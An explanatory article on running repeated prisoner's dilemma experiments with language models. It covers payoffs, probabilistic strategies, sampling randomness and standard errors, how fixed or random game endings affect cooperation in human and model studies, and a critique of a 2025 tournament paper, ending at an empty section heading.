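# Running repeated-game experiments on language models: random seeds, probabilistic strategies and the choice of when a game ends

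## Repeated games with players that do not always make the same move

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less when both defect than when both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Experiments with the game began as soon as it was devised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row.

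In recent years, researchers have had large language models play repeated games to see how often a model cooperates and how many points it collects. The result of any one game depends partly on chance, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time and some of its opponents also choose at random.

Here, a round is one simultaneous choice by all players, followed by payoffs. A game is a complete sequence of rounds between the same players, starting with no history. A condition is one combination of model, opponent, prompt and ending rule. Researchers usually run several games in each condition.

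### The payoffs

The commonest payoffs are those of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the early 1980s:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect (3 each instead of 1 each). The repeated game also needs 2R > T + S, because otherwise two players could do as well or better by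 taking turns exploiting each other. Here, two rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 6 points, while taking turns earns each player 5.

Other payoffs also satisfy both inequalities, such as the 4, 3, 1 and 0 used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small student project. With these payoffs, a lone defector gains one point over mutual cooperation instead of two, so neither the scores nor the cooperation rates are directly comparable with those from Axelrod's payoffs.

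### Strategies as probabilities

A strategy is a complete rule for playing the repeated game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines it as a map from histories to probabilities. A history h is the list of both players' moves in all earlier rounds. The strategy assigns a probability p to h, and the player cooperates in the next round with probability p and otherwise defects. If p is either 0 or 1 for every history, the strategy is deterministic. Otherwise it is probabilistic, and two games against the same opponent can differ.

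Five classical strategies recur throughout this literature. The table gives the probability of cooperating under each.

| Strategy | First round | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1, but 0 for ever once the opponent has defected | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | a fixed chance of forgiving |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
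| Random player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A 1985 formula by Molander, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the probability with which generous tit-for-tat should forgive a defection. It balances the gains from forgiving against the risk of exploitation by taking the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the probability is 1/3. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25%, which does not follow from the formula; *The Beginning and the End* (2013) also gives 1/3.) Experimenters do not always use this value. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models, set the probability at 10%. Two papers that report results against "generous tit-for-tat" may therefore have used noticeably different opponents.

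A language model fits the same definition, but its probabilities have to be estimated from its play. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves and after 4.5% of their defections, which is close to tit-for-tat. The figures for the older GPT-4o Mini were 67.2% and 18.3%, which are not close to any deterministic rule. These are averages over ten kinds of cooperation game and many opponents, so they describe a tendency rather than an exact rule.

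### How a language model takes part

The usual procedure comes from Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. The experimenter's program writes a prompt containing the rules with the payoffs in words, the history of all rounds so far, and a question asking for the next move. It sends this to the model, reads a move from the reply, gets the opponent's move, calculates the payoffs, and adds the round to the history before starting the next one. Akata and colleagues ran ten rounds per game. The model's only record of the game is the text in the prompt, so the experimenter decides how much of the past it can use. *The Memory Curse* (2026) made this its main variable, showing models between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

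Researchers mostly hide the name of the game, since the prisoner's dilemma probably appears often in a model's training data. Affonso labels the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. Gao and Raffo call them Blue and Yellow. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute strategies and that "you may use a mixed strategy", which means choosing at random between moves. If the model then varies its moves, it is to some extent following the prompt's suggestion.

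Experimenters also have to decide what to do when a reply doesn't give a move in the expected form. If a reply contained no recognisable label, Affonso discarded the whole game, which happened in under 1% of cases. Gao and Raffo asked again until they got only a B or Y. If a model tends to add an explanation when it is about to defect, for example, asking again will raise its measured cooperation.

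### Where chance comes in

One source of this variation is the model itself. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Affonso used a temperature of 1.0. Akata and colleagues used zero, at which a model should always take the most likely token. Using zero to remove noise changes what the experiment measures. A model that would cooperate 70% of the time in some situation at temperature 1 would cooperate every time at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. The noise can be large. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, the results of two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two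 models.

The opponent adds randomness of its own if it is a random player, generous tit-for-tat or another language model. The ending may also be random. If the game stops with a set probability after each round, some games are much longer than others, and players who know that probability have different reasons to cooperate than players who know which round is last. Payoffs can be random too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a player who cooperates alone receives S plus a random amount that averages zero. Each player has to infer the other's move from its own payoff, and will sometimes be wrong.

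Experimenters also add some randomness. Affonso drew a new pair of letters for every game and shuffled the order of the options in every round, so that a preference for the letter J would not be mistaken for a preference for cooperation. A seed, the starting number of a random-number generator, can make some of these draws repeatable, but not necessarily all of them.

### What one early move can do

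Suppose, as an invented example, that a model plays exactly like tit-for-tat from the second round on, but opens with cooperation in only 60% of its games. Its opponent is tit-for-tat. Here are two six-round games, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, model | C | C | C | C | C | C | 18 |
| Game A, tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | C | C | 18 |
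| Game B, model | D | C | D | C | D | C | 15 |
| Game B, tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | C | D | 15 |

The model, opponent and prompt are the same in both games, but a different draw in round 1 led to a cooperation rate of 100% in one game and 50% in the other. Against grim trigger, the same opening would have lowered the model's score further, to 9, with the model cooperating in only one of six rounds. Against generous tit-for-tat with a 1/3 chance of forgiving, the pair could return to cooperation in round 2, 4 or 6, but in about 30% of such games they would not do so in any of those rounds.

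The effect does not depend on the invented numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with some small probability, their average payoff in a long game drifts to that of two random players, (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round instead of 3. In an extreme case from 2023, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

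### Standard error and what counts as one observation

Suppose the invented model plays ten games against tit-for-tat. Six go like game A and four like game B, so the average cooperation rate is 80%. Another ten games might have given 70% or 90%. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the one that endlessly many games would give. It is estimated as the standard deviation of the ten results divided by the square root of the number of games. The standard deviation measures how far the results spread around their average. Here it is 25.8 percentage points, so the standard error is 25.8/√10 = 8.2 points.

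A 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 64% to 96%. If someone repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. The factor 1.96 assumes many games. With only ten, statisticians would use 2.26, which widens the interval to about 62% to 98%.

These ten games provide only ten independent observations, however many moves each contains, because chance entered each game once, at the start, and every later move followed from the first. Had each game lasted 50 rounds, 400 of the 500 moves would have been cooperative. The textbook formula for yes-or-no data would then give an error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, which is too small because the formula assumes 500 independent observations. Longer games would shrink the calculated error further without adding information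 about how often the model opens with a defection. Real models draw again in every round, so their moves are less dependent on one another, but each prompt contains the earlier moves, so some dependence remains.

Miller treats the same problem in reading tests where several questions share one passage. The questions correspond to the rounds of a repeated game, and the passage to the game itself. A group of answers about the same passage counts as a single observation if the answers are perfectly correlated and as one observation per answer if they are uncorrelated, and most data lie in between. On the reading test DROP, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

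Gao and Raffo ran one game of 100 rounds per model and condition. Phi, a small Microsoft model, cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners. If the rounds were independent, this 22-point difference would have a standard error of under 7 points and would look decisive. But a single game per condition doesn't show how much Phi's cooperation rate varies from one game to the next. Gao and Raffo ran no significance test because their data did not meet the assumptions of such a test. *The Memory Curse* repeated each setting three times, which allows a very rough estimate of the variation between games.

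Affonso's figures treat each whole game as one observation. GPT-5.4 cooperated at an average rate of 48.4% over 80 games, with a standard deviation of 39.2 points. The standard error is 39.2/√80 = 4.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 39.8% to 57.0%. The 80 games cover ten kinds of game, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and many different opponents. Much of the spread presumably comes from the opponents, since a player resembling tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with an unconditional cooperator and hardly ever cooperates with an unconditional defector. Affonso ran GPT-5.4 only once in each combination of game and opponent, so the data are not enough to separate that spread from chance.

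### What the experiments compare

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their averages, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Affonso's average cooperation rate for GPT-4.1 was 53.7%, also with a standard error of about 4.4 points. This is 5.3 points above GPT-5.4, but the difference has a standard error of 6.2 points, so these games do not show which of the two cooperates more. The 70-point gap between GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) is far too large to be explained by such errors. When two models have played the same opponents, Miller advises subtracting their scores opponent by opponent before averaging, which removes much of the spread that the opponents cause.

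The cooperation rate can be averaged over games or over rounds, and the two averages may differ widely when games end at random. If one game ends after 2 rounds of cooperation and another after 18 rounds of defection, the rate is 50% averaged over games and 10% averaged over rounds. Payoffs need to be reported separately, because a player who always defects against one who always cooperates has a cooperation rate of zero but earns the maximum of 5 points a round.

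Researchers use cooperation and payoff to compare one model with another, or to compare how one model plays against different opponents. They also vary the prompt, as Akata and colleagues did with their remark about mistakes, or change the ending from a fixed number of rounds to a random stop.

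## How the ending of a game changes the incentive to cooperate: Axelrod's tournaments and experiments with people

### A known last round

Suppose two players know that their game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round 10, neither can lose anything later by defecting, so both defect, as they would in a single-round game. Both can foresee this, so they know that cooperating in round 9 cannot earn any reward in round 10, and they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and it gives the same answer for any known number of rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting throughout earns each player 10 points, while cooperating throughout would have earned each of them 30.

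The argument assumes that both players know the number of rounds, care only about their own points and make no mistakes. It also assumes that each is sure the other reasons this way, and is sure that the other is sure, through as many steps as there are rounds. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reviews two theories that relax these assumptions. David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that some doubt about the other player can be enough to sustain cooperation for part of the game. If the other might be a grim-trigger player, even a selfish player can gain by cooperating until near the end. Roy Radner proposed in 1986 that players may be content to come close to the best possible score. They may then ignore the gain behind each step of the argument, which is only 2 points (5 instead of 3) for defecting one round before the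 other player would, however long the game is.

Backward induction is also the wrong way to choose moves against an opponent that follows a fixed rule. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 14 points, one who always cooperates earns 30, and one who cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32. A language model that knows it is facing tit-for-tat and defects from the start is therefore playing badly, even though it knows which round is last.

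### A random stop

Under random stopping, the game continues after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the players never know whether a round is the last. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or four rounds if δ is 3/4. The expected number of remaining rounds is the same however long the game has already lasted, so backward induction has no last round to start from.

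Take two grim-trigger players. If both keep cooperating, each expects 3(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

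Tit-for-tat needs a higher continuation probability, δ, to sustain cooperation because it forgives. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²). This simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. The table gives the expected points against tit-for-tat.

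| Continuation probability | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.75 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 60.0 | 24.0 | 51.3 |

Grim trigger meets a stricter standard called subgame perfection, which requires that players also be willing to carry out their threats. Once both players are defecting for ever, neither gains by cooperating alone. Tit-for-tat does not meet this standard. When δ is above 2/3, a tit-for-tat player who has just suffered a defection would earn more by ignoring it than by retaliating and setting off the alternating sequence.

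Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain, because both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Which equilibrium is more attractive depends on what a player expects the other to do. Suppose δ is 3/4 and a player considers only grim trigger and always defect. Grim trigger earns 12 points against itself and 3 against always defect, while always defect earns 8 against grim trigger and 4 against itself. Grim trigger is then the better choice if the player thinks the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is above 1/5.

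A fixed game of four rounds has the same four payoffs. But knowing when the game ends makes a third strategy attractive, because a player who cooperates for three rounds and defects in the fourth earns 14 points against grim trigger.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod used both kinds of ending. For his first tournament, he invited game theorists to send in computer programs and received 14. He added a random player and had every program play every other program and a copy of itself in games of exactly 200 rounds. Some programs made random choices, so he repeated the whole round robin five times to get more stable scores. The winner was tit-for-tat, sent in by Anatol Rapoport.

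The entrants knew the number of rounds, so they could write programs that defected at the end. This gained them very little, since a program that cooperates with tit-for-tat for 199 rounds and then defects scores 602 points, compared with 600 for cooperating throughout. But it complicated Axelrod's main finding, which was that "nice" programs, those that are never the first to defect, did best. He had to widen the definition of "nice" to include programs that defected first only in the last few rounds.

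Axelrod changed the ending rule for his second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Each game had a 0.00346 probability of ending after each round, which he chose to make the median length 200 rounds. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he explained that the tournament avoided end-game effects because nobody knew when the last move would come. Tit-for-tat won again. The new rule removed the known last round, but the continuation probability, 0.99654, was far above both thresholds, so players still had reason to protect future cooperation.

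Axelrod did not draw a new length for every game. He drew five lengths once, 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, and had every pair of programs play one game of each. No program could then do better than another because it happened to get longer games. The drawback was that the whole tournament rested on five draws. They averaged 151 rounds, while the expected average was 1/0.00346, or 289. (It is higher than the median because a few random games are very long.)

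The incentives in these tournaments acted on the people who wrote the programs, and those people had to commit to a strategy before the games began. Economists ran laboratory experiments to find out whether the ending changes how players behave during a game.

### Fixed and random endings of the same expected length

A higher continuation probability makes the future more important, but it also makes games longer on average. If people cooperate more in longer games for some other reason, an experiment that varies only the continuation probability cannot separate the two effects. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, solved this by comparing games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same expected length.

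He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, for eight sessions. In half of them, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round, and the game continued with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and everyone knew it. Participants played up to ten games under each rule, never meeting the same person twice, and earned money in proportion to their points. Dal Bó left out each person's first three games under each rule, when people were still learning. The remaining games gave these cooperation rates in the first round, the only one in which both groups expected equally many rounds to come:

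| Expected number of rounds | Random ending | Fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 46.2% | 34.6% |

The two groups behaved alike when there was only one round, so they probably did not differ much to begin with. By the fourth round, the cooperation rate was 34.6% under random stopping and 10.6% in the fixed game, where round 4 was the last. Overestimating the length of the randomly ending game is unlikely to explain the difference, because 92.7% of participants in an additional experiment estimated it correctly or too low.

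Dal Bó also tested the threshold, using two sets of payoffs. In both, a lone defector got 100 points and a lone cooperator got 10. The first set gave each player 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, so the threshold was (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 0.54. The second gave 75 and 45, for a threshold of 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, the theory therefore allows cooperation only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds with the second set and in 3.2% with the first.

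Earlier evidence had been less clear. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.5 to 0.895 in a 1978 experiment, and first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 30% to 36%. In their 1983 experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 37% and then fell to 29%. Dal Bó points out that their participants played against the experimenter, who used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and that payment was not proportional to points.

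Some experimenters instead fix the number of rounds without telling the players, a design called a hidden horizon. This avoids a known last round, but Dal Bó objects that the experimenter then cannot control what players believe about the ending. The players also don't know each other's beliefs. One person may expect three more rounds and another thirty, so no one can calculate a threshold for them.

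### People have to learn what a fixed ending means

*The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2011) compared four rules for ending a game: a known ending, an unknown ending, and random endings with a high and a low continuation probability. Only the high probability was above the threshold. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between any of the rules, although the rule may have affected how cooperation changed over time and near the end. Games with a longer expected length produced significantly more cooperation.

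This seems to contradict Dal Bó, but Normann and Wallace suggest that people may need to play the whole game several times before backward induction affects their choices much. Dal Bó's data fit that explanation. In the second and third games under each rule, cooperation over all rounds was about 30% in the fixed four-round games and 28% under the matching random rule. By the tenth game, it had fallen to 21% in the fixed games and risen to 46% under the random rule.

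Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) ran a much larger set of randomly ending games for *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, with each participant playing between 23 and 77 games. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as participants gained experience.

Embrey and colleagues studied how people learn in games of fixed length. Two well-known experiments with ten-round games had found opposite effects of experience. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) found that people intended to defect earlier as they gained experience, going from an average of round 9.2 in their 13th game to round 7.4 in their 25th. James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) found that the first defection came later, going from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

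To find out why, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Each player got 51 if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 87 and the cooperator 5 when the temptation to defect was strong, or 63 and 22 when it was weak. The table shows cooperation rates for the first 15 games and for the later ones.

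| Temptation and length | First round, early games | First round, later games | Last round, early games | Last round, later games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 4 rounds | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Strong, 8 rounds | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Weak, 4 rounds | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Weak, 8 rounds | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

In the eight-round games, experience raised cooperation at the start and lowered it at the end. Embrey and colleagues explain this by two kinds of learning. At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate as long as the other player does, then defect from some chosen round onwards. In the eight-round games with weak temptation, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. This removes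 many early defections, so the average first defection comes later. People also learn to defect just before they expect the other player to, which makes the chosen round earlier. Among pairs who got past round 1 in these games, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games. Average cooperation over all rounds combines the two effects, so it can rise or fall with experience.

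The unravelling that backward induction predicts does occur, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. When games had eight rounds and the temptation to defect was weak, first-round cooperation could still be above 80%. They also describe an experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017), in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilised after the first week, sustained by about 40% of the participants, who never defected first even when this lowered their scores.

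The number of steps in the argument seems to matter less than the payoffs. In both the eight-round game with strong temptation and the four-round game with weak temptation, grim trigger beats always defect if the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is above 41%. First-round cooperation was almost identical in the early games, at 49.3% and 49.0%. The later gap of 12 points was not statistically significant, but with three sessions for each game, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

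### The lengths that people happen to experience

In theory, people's choices in a randomly ending game should depend only on the continuation probability, not on how long earlier games lasted. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, tested this with data from 103 laboratory sessions in 11 papers. All participants in a session played a series of randomly ending games with the same sequence of lengths. They called a session's early games long if more than two-thirds of the games in its first third lasted at least the median length that theory predicts.

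In sessions where the early games were long, people cooperated in the first round of about 46% of the remaining games, compared with 32% in other sessions. The 14-point difference has a standard error of 5.3 points, treating each session as one independent observation. The difference falls to 10 points after controlling for the payoffs and the continuation probability. Mengel and colleagues also checked whether the lengths of the last games "predicted" cooperation in the first ones, and found that they did not. The lengths of games in the first third of a session mattered at least as much as those of more recent games. The effect persisted in sessions of 72 games or more.

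Such an effect can distort a comparison between fixed and random endings. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2015) found more cooperation under a fixed ending, the opposite of Dal Bó's result. Their participants could change their move at any moment during a game that lasted either exactly 20 seconds or a random time averaging 20 seconds. However, 81% of the early random games were shorter than the theoretical median. Mengel and colleagues repeated the experiment in three versions. The first used the original random lengths, the second inverted the sequence so that short games became long and long ones short, and the third used a separately drawn length for every pair.

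| Ending | Average length of early games | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 seconds | 20.0 seconds | 54.0% |
| Random, original lengths | 17.6 seconds | 39.6% |
| Random, inverted lengths | 24.0 seconds | 50.9% |
| Random, separate draw for each pair | 19.6 seconds | 47.4% |

The advantage of the fixed ending fell from 14 points with the original lengths to 3 with the inverted ones. With separate draws it was about 7 points and not statistically significant. The original finding depended partly on one unrepresentative set of draws, but Dal Bó's result did not appear even with separate draws. The ability to react within a fraction of a second may change the game, since a player who defects first gains only a brief advantage.

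Mengel and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone. The experiment used four versions of the game and compared a fixed length of five rounds with a random ending of the same expected length. Random endings produced more cooperation in two versions and less in the other two, with one significant difference in each direction. In the version closest to Dal Bó's, where two players each chose whether to contribute, cooperation was 54.5% with the fixed ending and 41.2% with the random one. Dal Bó's result therefore does not always hold, even for games with the same basic structure.

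A language model can learn from the lengths of earlier games only if the experimenter includes those games in its prompt. Leaving them out removes this source of bias. Either way, randomly drawn game lengths vary widely, so with only a few draws, one condition can have longer games than another by chance.

### Random stopping and discounting

For a player who cares only about expected points, a 3/4 chance of another round is equivalent to a certain round in which all payoffs are worth 3/4 as much. Economists call reducing the payoffs in this way discounting. The calculation of the thresholds relies on this equivalence. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested whether people treat the two situations the same way.

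In the experiment, 192 students played under one of four rules, all with a discount factor or continuation probability of 3/4. The first rule was ordinary random stopping. Under the second, students played four guaranteed rounds in which the payoffs shrank by a quarter each round, then random stopping began and the payoffs shrank no further. The game lengths came from the same random draws, so chance differences in length could not explain a difference in results. The threshold for cooperation was 0.29 under both of these rules.

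With ordinary random stopping, people cooperated in 75% of first rounds. When discounting came before random stopping, they cooperated in 53%, even though they could expect seven rounds instead of four. Fréchette and Yuksel estimated from the moves that 14% of participants always defected with ordinary random stopping and 26% did when discounting came first. The estimated share using grim trigger fell from 32% to 10%.

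The third rule kept random stopping but told players only after each block of four rounds whether the game had already ended. First-round cooperation was 61%. Under the fourth rule, players played four rounds with discounted payoffs, then made a single choice between grim trigger and always defect in place of the remaining rounds. Cooperation began at 68% but fell sharply over the four rounds, as in a game with a fixed ending.

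When Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs so that the threshold rose to 0.86, above the actual value of 3/4, first-round cooperation dropped to between 18% and 25% under all four rules. The theory predicted the direction of the change each time, but not the level of cooperation, which differed by up to 22 points between rules that are equivalent under the theory. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because there were only three sessions per rule.

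People may also misjudge a random ending. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had participants play against robots they knew were using grim trigger, which removed doubt about the opponent's strategy. They note that people may believe a game becomes more likely to stop the longer it lasts, even when they know the stated probability is constant. Someone who believes this has a growing reason to defect as the game goes on, much as if a known last round were approaching.

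## Fifty rounds or a 5% chance of stopping, with 20 seeds: a 2025 tournament against 240 classical strategies

In 2025, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft held an Axelrod-style tournament for language models. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against 240 strategies that researchers have written since Axelrod's first tournament in 1980. Some games lasted exactly 50 rounds, and the others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds because both the models and the probabilistic strategies make random choices.

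If each model played every strategy 20 times under each ending, it played 240 × 2 × 20 = 9,600 games. That is plenty for estimating a model's average over the whole tournament, but 20 games are few for comparing two models against a single opponent.

### What Singh and colleagues report about the design

The program sent the model the game's history as chat messages and asked it to cooperate or defect. The prompt named the game, which most researchers avoid doing. Singh and colleagues tried several wordings in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. Choosing it this way made the main experiment less noisy, but readers can't tell how much the results depend on the wording.

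In the fixed games, both players knew the number of rounds from the start. Singh and colleagues do not say whether the model knew about the 5% chance of stopping in the randomly ending games, and the prompt they print breaks off at the payoffs. If the model knew, it would face a continuation probability of 0.95, far above the thresholds for sustaining cooperation; otherwise, it would be playing a game with a hidden horizon.

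The 2025 paper also does not report the temperature or what the seed controlled. The seed could have set the opponent's random moves, the lengths of the randomly ending games, the model's token sampling, or all three. Many of the 240 strategies are deterministic, so only the model could make one game differ from the next. At temperature zero, the 20 games against such an opponent could be nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times at temperature zero, and the answers hardly varied between repeats. Counting all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30).

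Singh and colleagues do not name the models they tested. They also do not report results separately for the two endings, so their tournament provides no evidence on whether the ending changed how the models played.

### Wins, scores and switching opponents

The models steadily gained wins and points on their opponents during the games. They settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative strategies and moved towards defection against strategies that often defected. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They report an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round" but don't explain the unit.

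Wins are a poor measure of success in this game. A player who always defects will at least tie every game, whereas tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. Axelrod ranked programs by total points, so tit-for-tat could come first without winning a game.

Singh and colleagues also describe the models as nice, provocable and generous. The appendix has a table of such traits, but it lists 13 classical strategies and no language model. At least one row, the one for suspicious tit-for-tat, cannot be right as labelled. It describes a strategy that forgives every defection and never retaliates, but suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the opponent's last move, so it answers every defection with another. The row would make more sense as a description of a model playing against suspicious tit-for-tat.

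In a second experiment, the opponent changed strategy in the middle of the game. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues measured adaptation by the number of rounds until recovery. But if the opponent keeps defecting, returning to cooperation is the wrong adaptation, because cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1.

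### The ten human participants

Ten people recruited online each played against an opponent with a fixed strategy, an opponent that switched strategies, and the best-performing model. The table shows their results and the model's. Adaptation is measured in rounds, and the cooperation rate covers only the rounds after the switch.

| Players | Adaptation | Cooperation rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
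| People against a fixed strategy | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 78.5% ± 5.2 | 4.12 ± 0.15 |
| People against a switching strategy | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 4.8 | 3.76 ± 0.19 |
| People against the model | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 69.1% ± 5.0 | 3.95 ± 0.17 |
| Model against a fixed strategy | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 81.4% ± 3.9 | 4.25 ± 0.12 |
| Model against a switching strategy | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8% ± 4.4 | 4.01 ± 0.15 |

The paper by Singh and colleagues contradicts itself about who adapted faster. According to the abstract, the models adapt as well as people or better, but the introduction lists the models' slower adaptation as one of the main findings. The table supports the abstract, with adaptation taking 3.7 rounds for the model and 5.4 for people. The introduction also mentions a difference of 24.5 rounds, more than four times the longest adaptation time in the table. According to the text below the table, people maintain more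 cooperation after the switch, but the table shows 66.8% for the model and 62.3% for people. It is also unclear what adaptation means against a fixed strategy, since that opponent never switches.

Singh and colleagues do not say what their ± figures mean, and the conclusion depends on that meaning. The table below uses the 1.7-round difference in adaptation to a switching opponent and assumes that the model played 20 games.

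| If ± means | Standard error of the difference | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.37 rounds | 4.6 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 0.64 rounds | 2.7 |
| Standard error | 1.25 rounds | 1.4 |

Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is at least about two standard errors. Under the first two readings, the model adapted significantly faster, and under the third it did not. The third seems most likely, because a standard deviation of about 5 points would mean the ten people cooperated at nearly the same rate, which would be surprising in this game.

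The payoffs are a more serious problem, because all five are higher than the cooperation rates allow, although one is too high by less than 0.01. A player earns at most 3 points in a round when cooperating and at most 5 when defecting. A player who cooperates in a share c of rounds can therefore average at most 3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 2c points, and only if the opponent always cooperates. With c at 81.4%, the maximum is 3.37 points, but the table gives 4.25.

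The 4.25 would be too high even if the payoffs covered the whole game and the cooperation rates covered only the part after the switch. A player who defected throughout the first half against a constant cooperator would earn 5 points a round there and at most 3.37 in the second half, an average of at most 4.19. Singh and colleagues may have calculated the payoffs on another scale, or there may be an error. Readers cannot check, because the paper's conference checklist still has "TODO" as the answer on sharing data and code.

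### What 20 games show about one pairing

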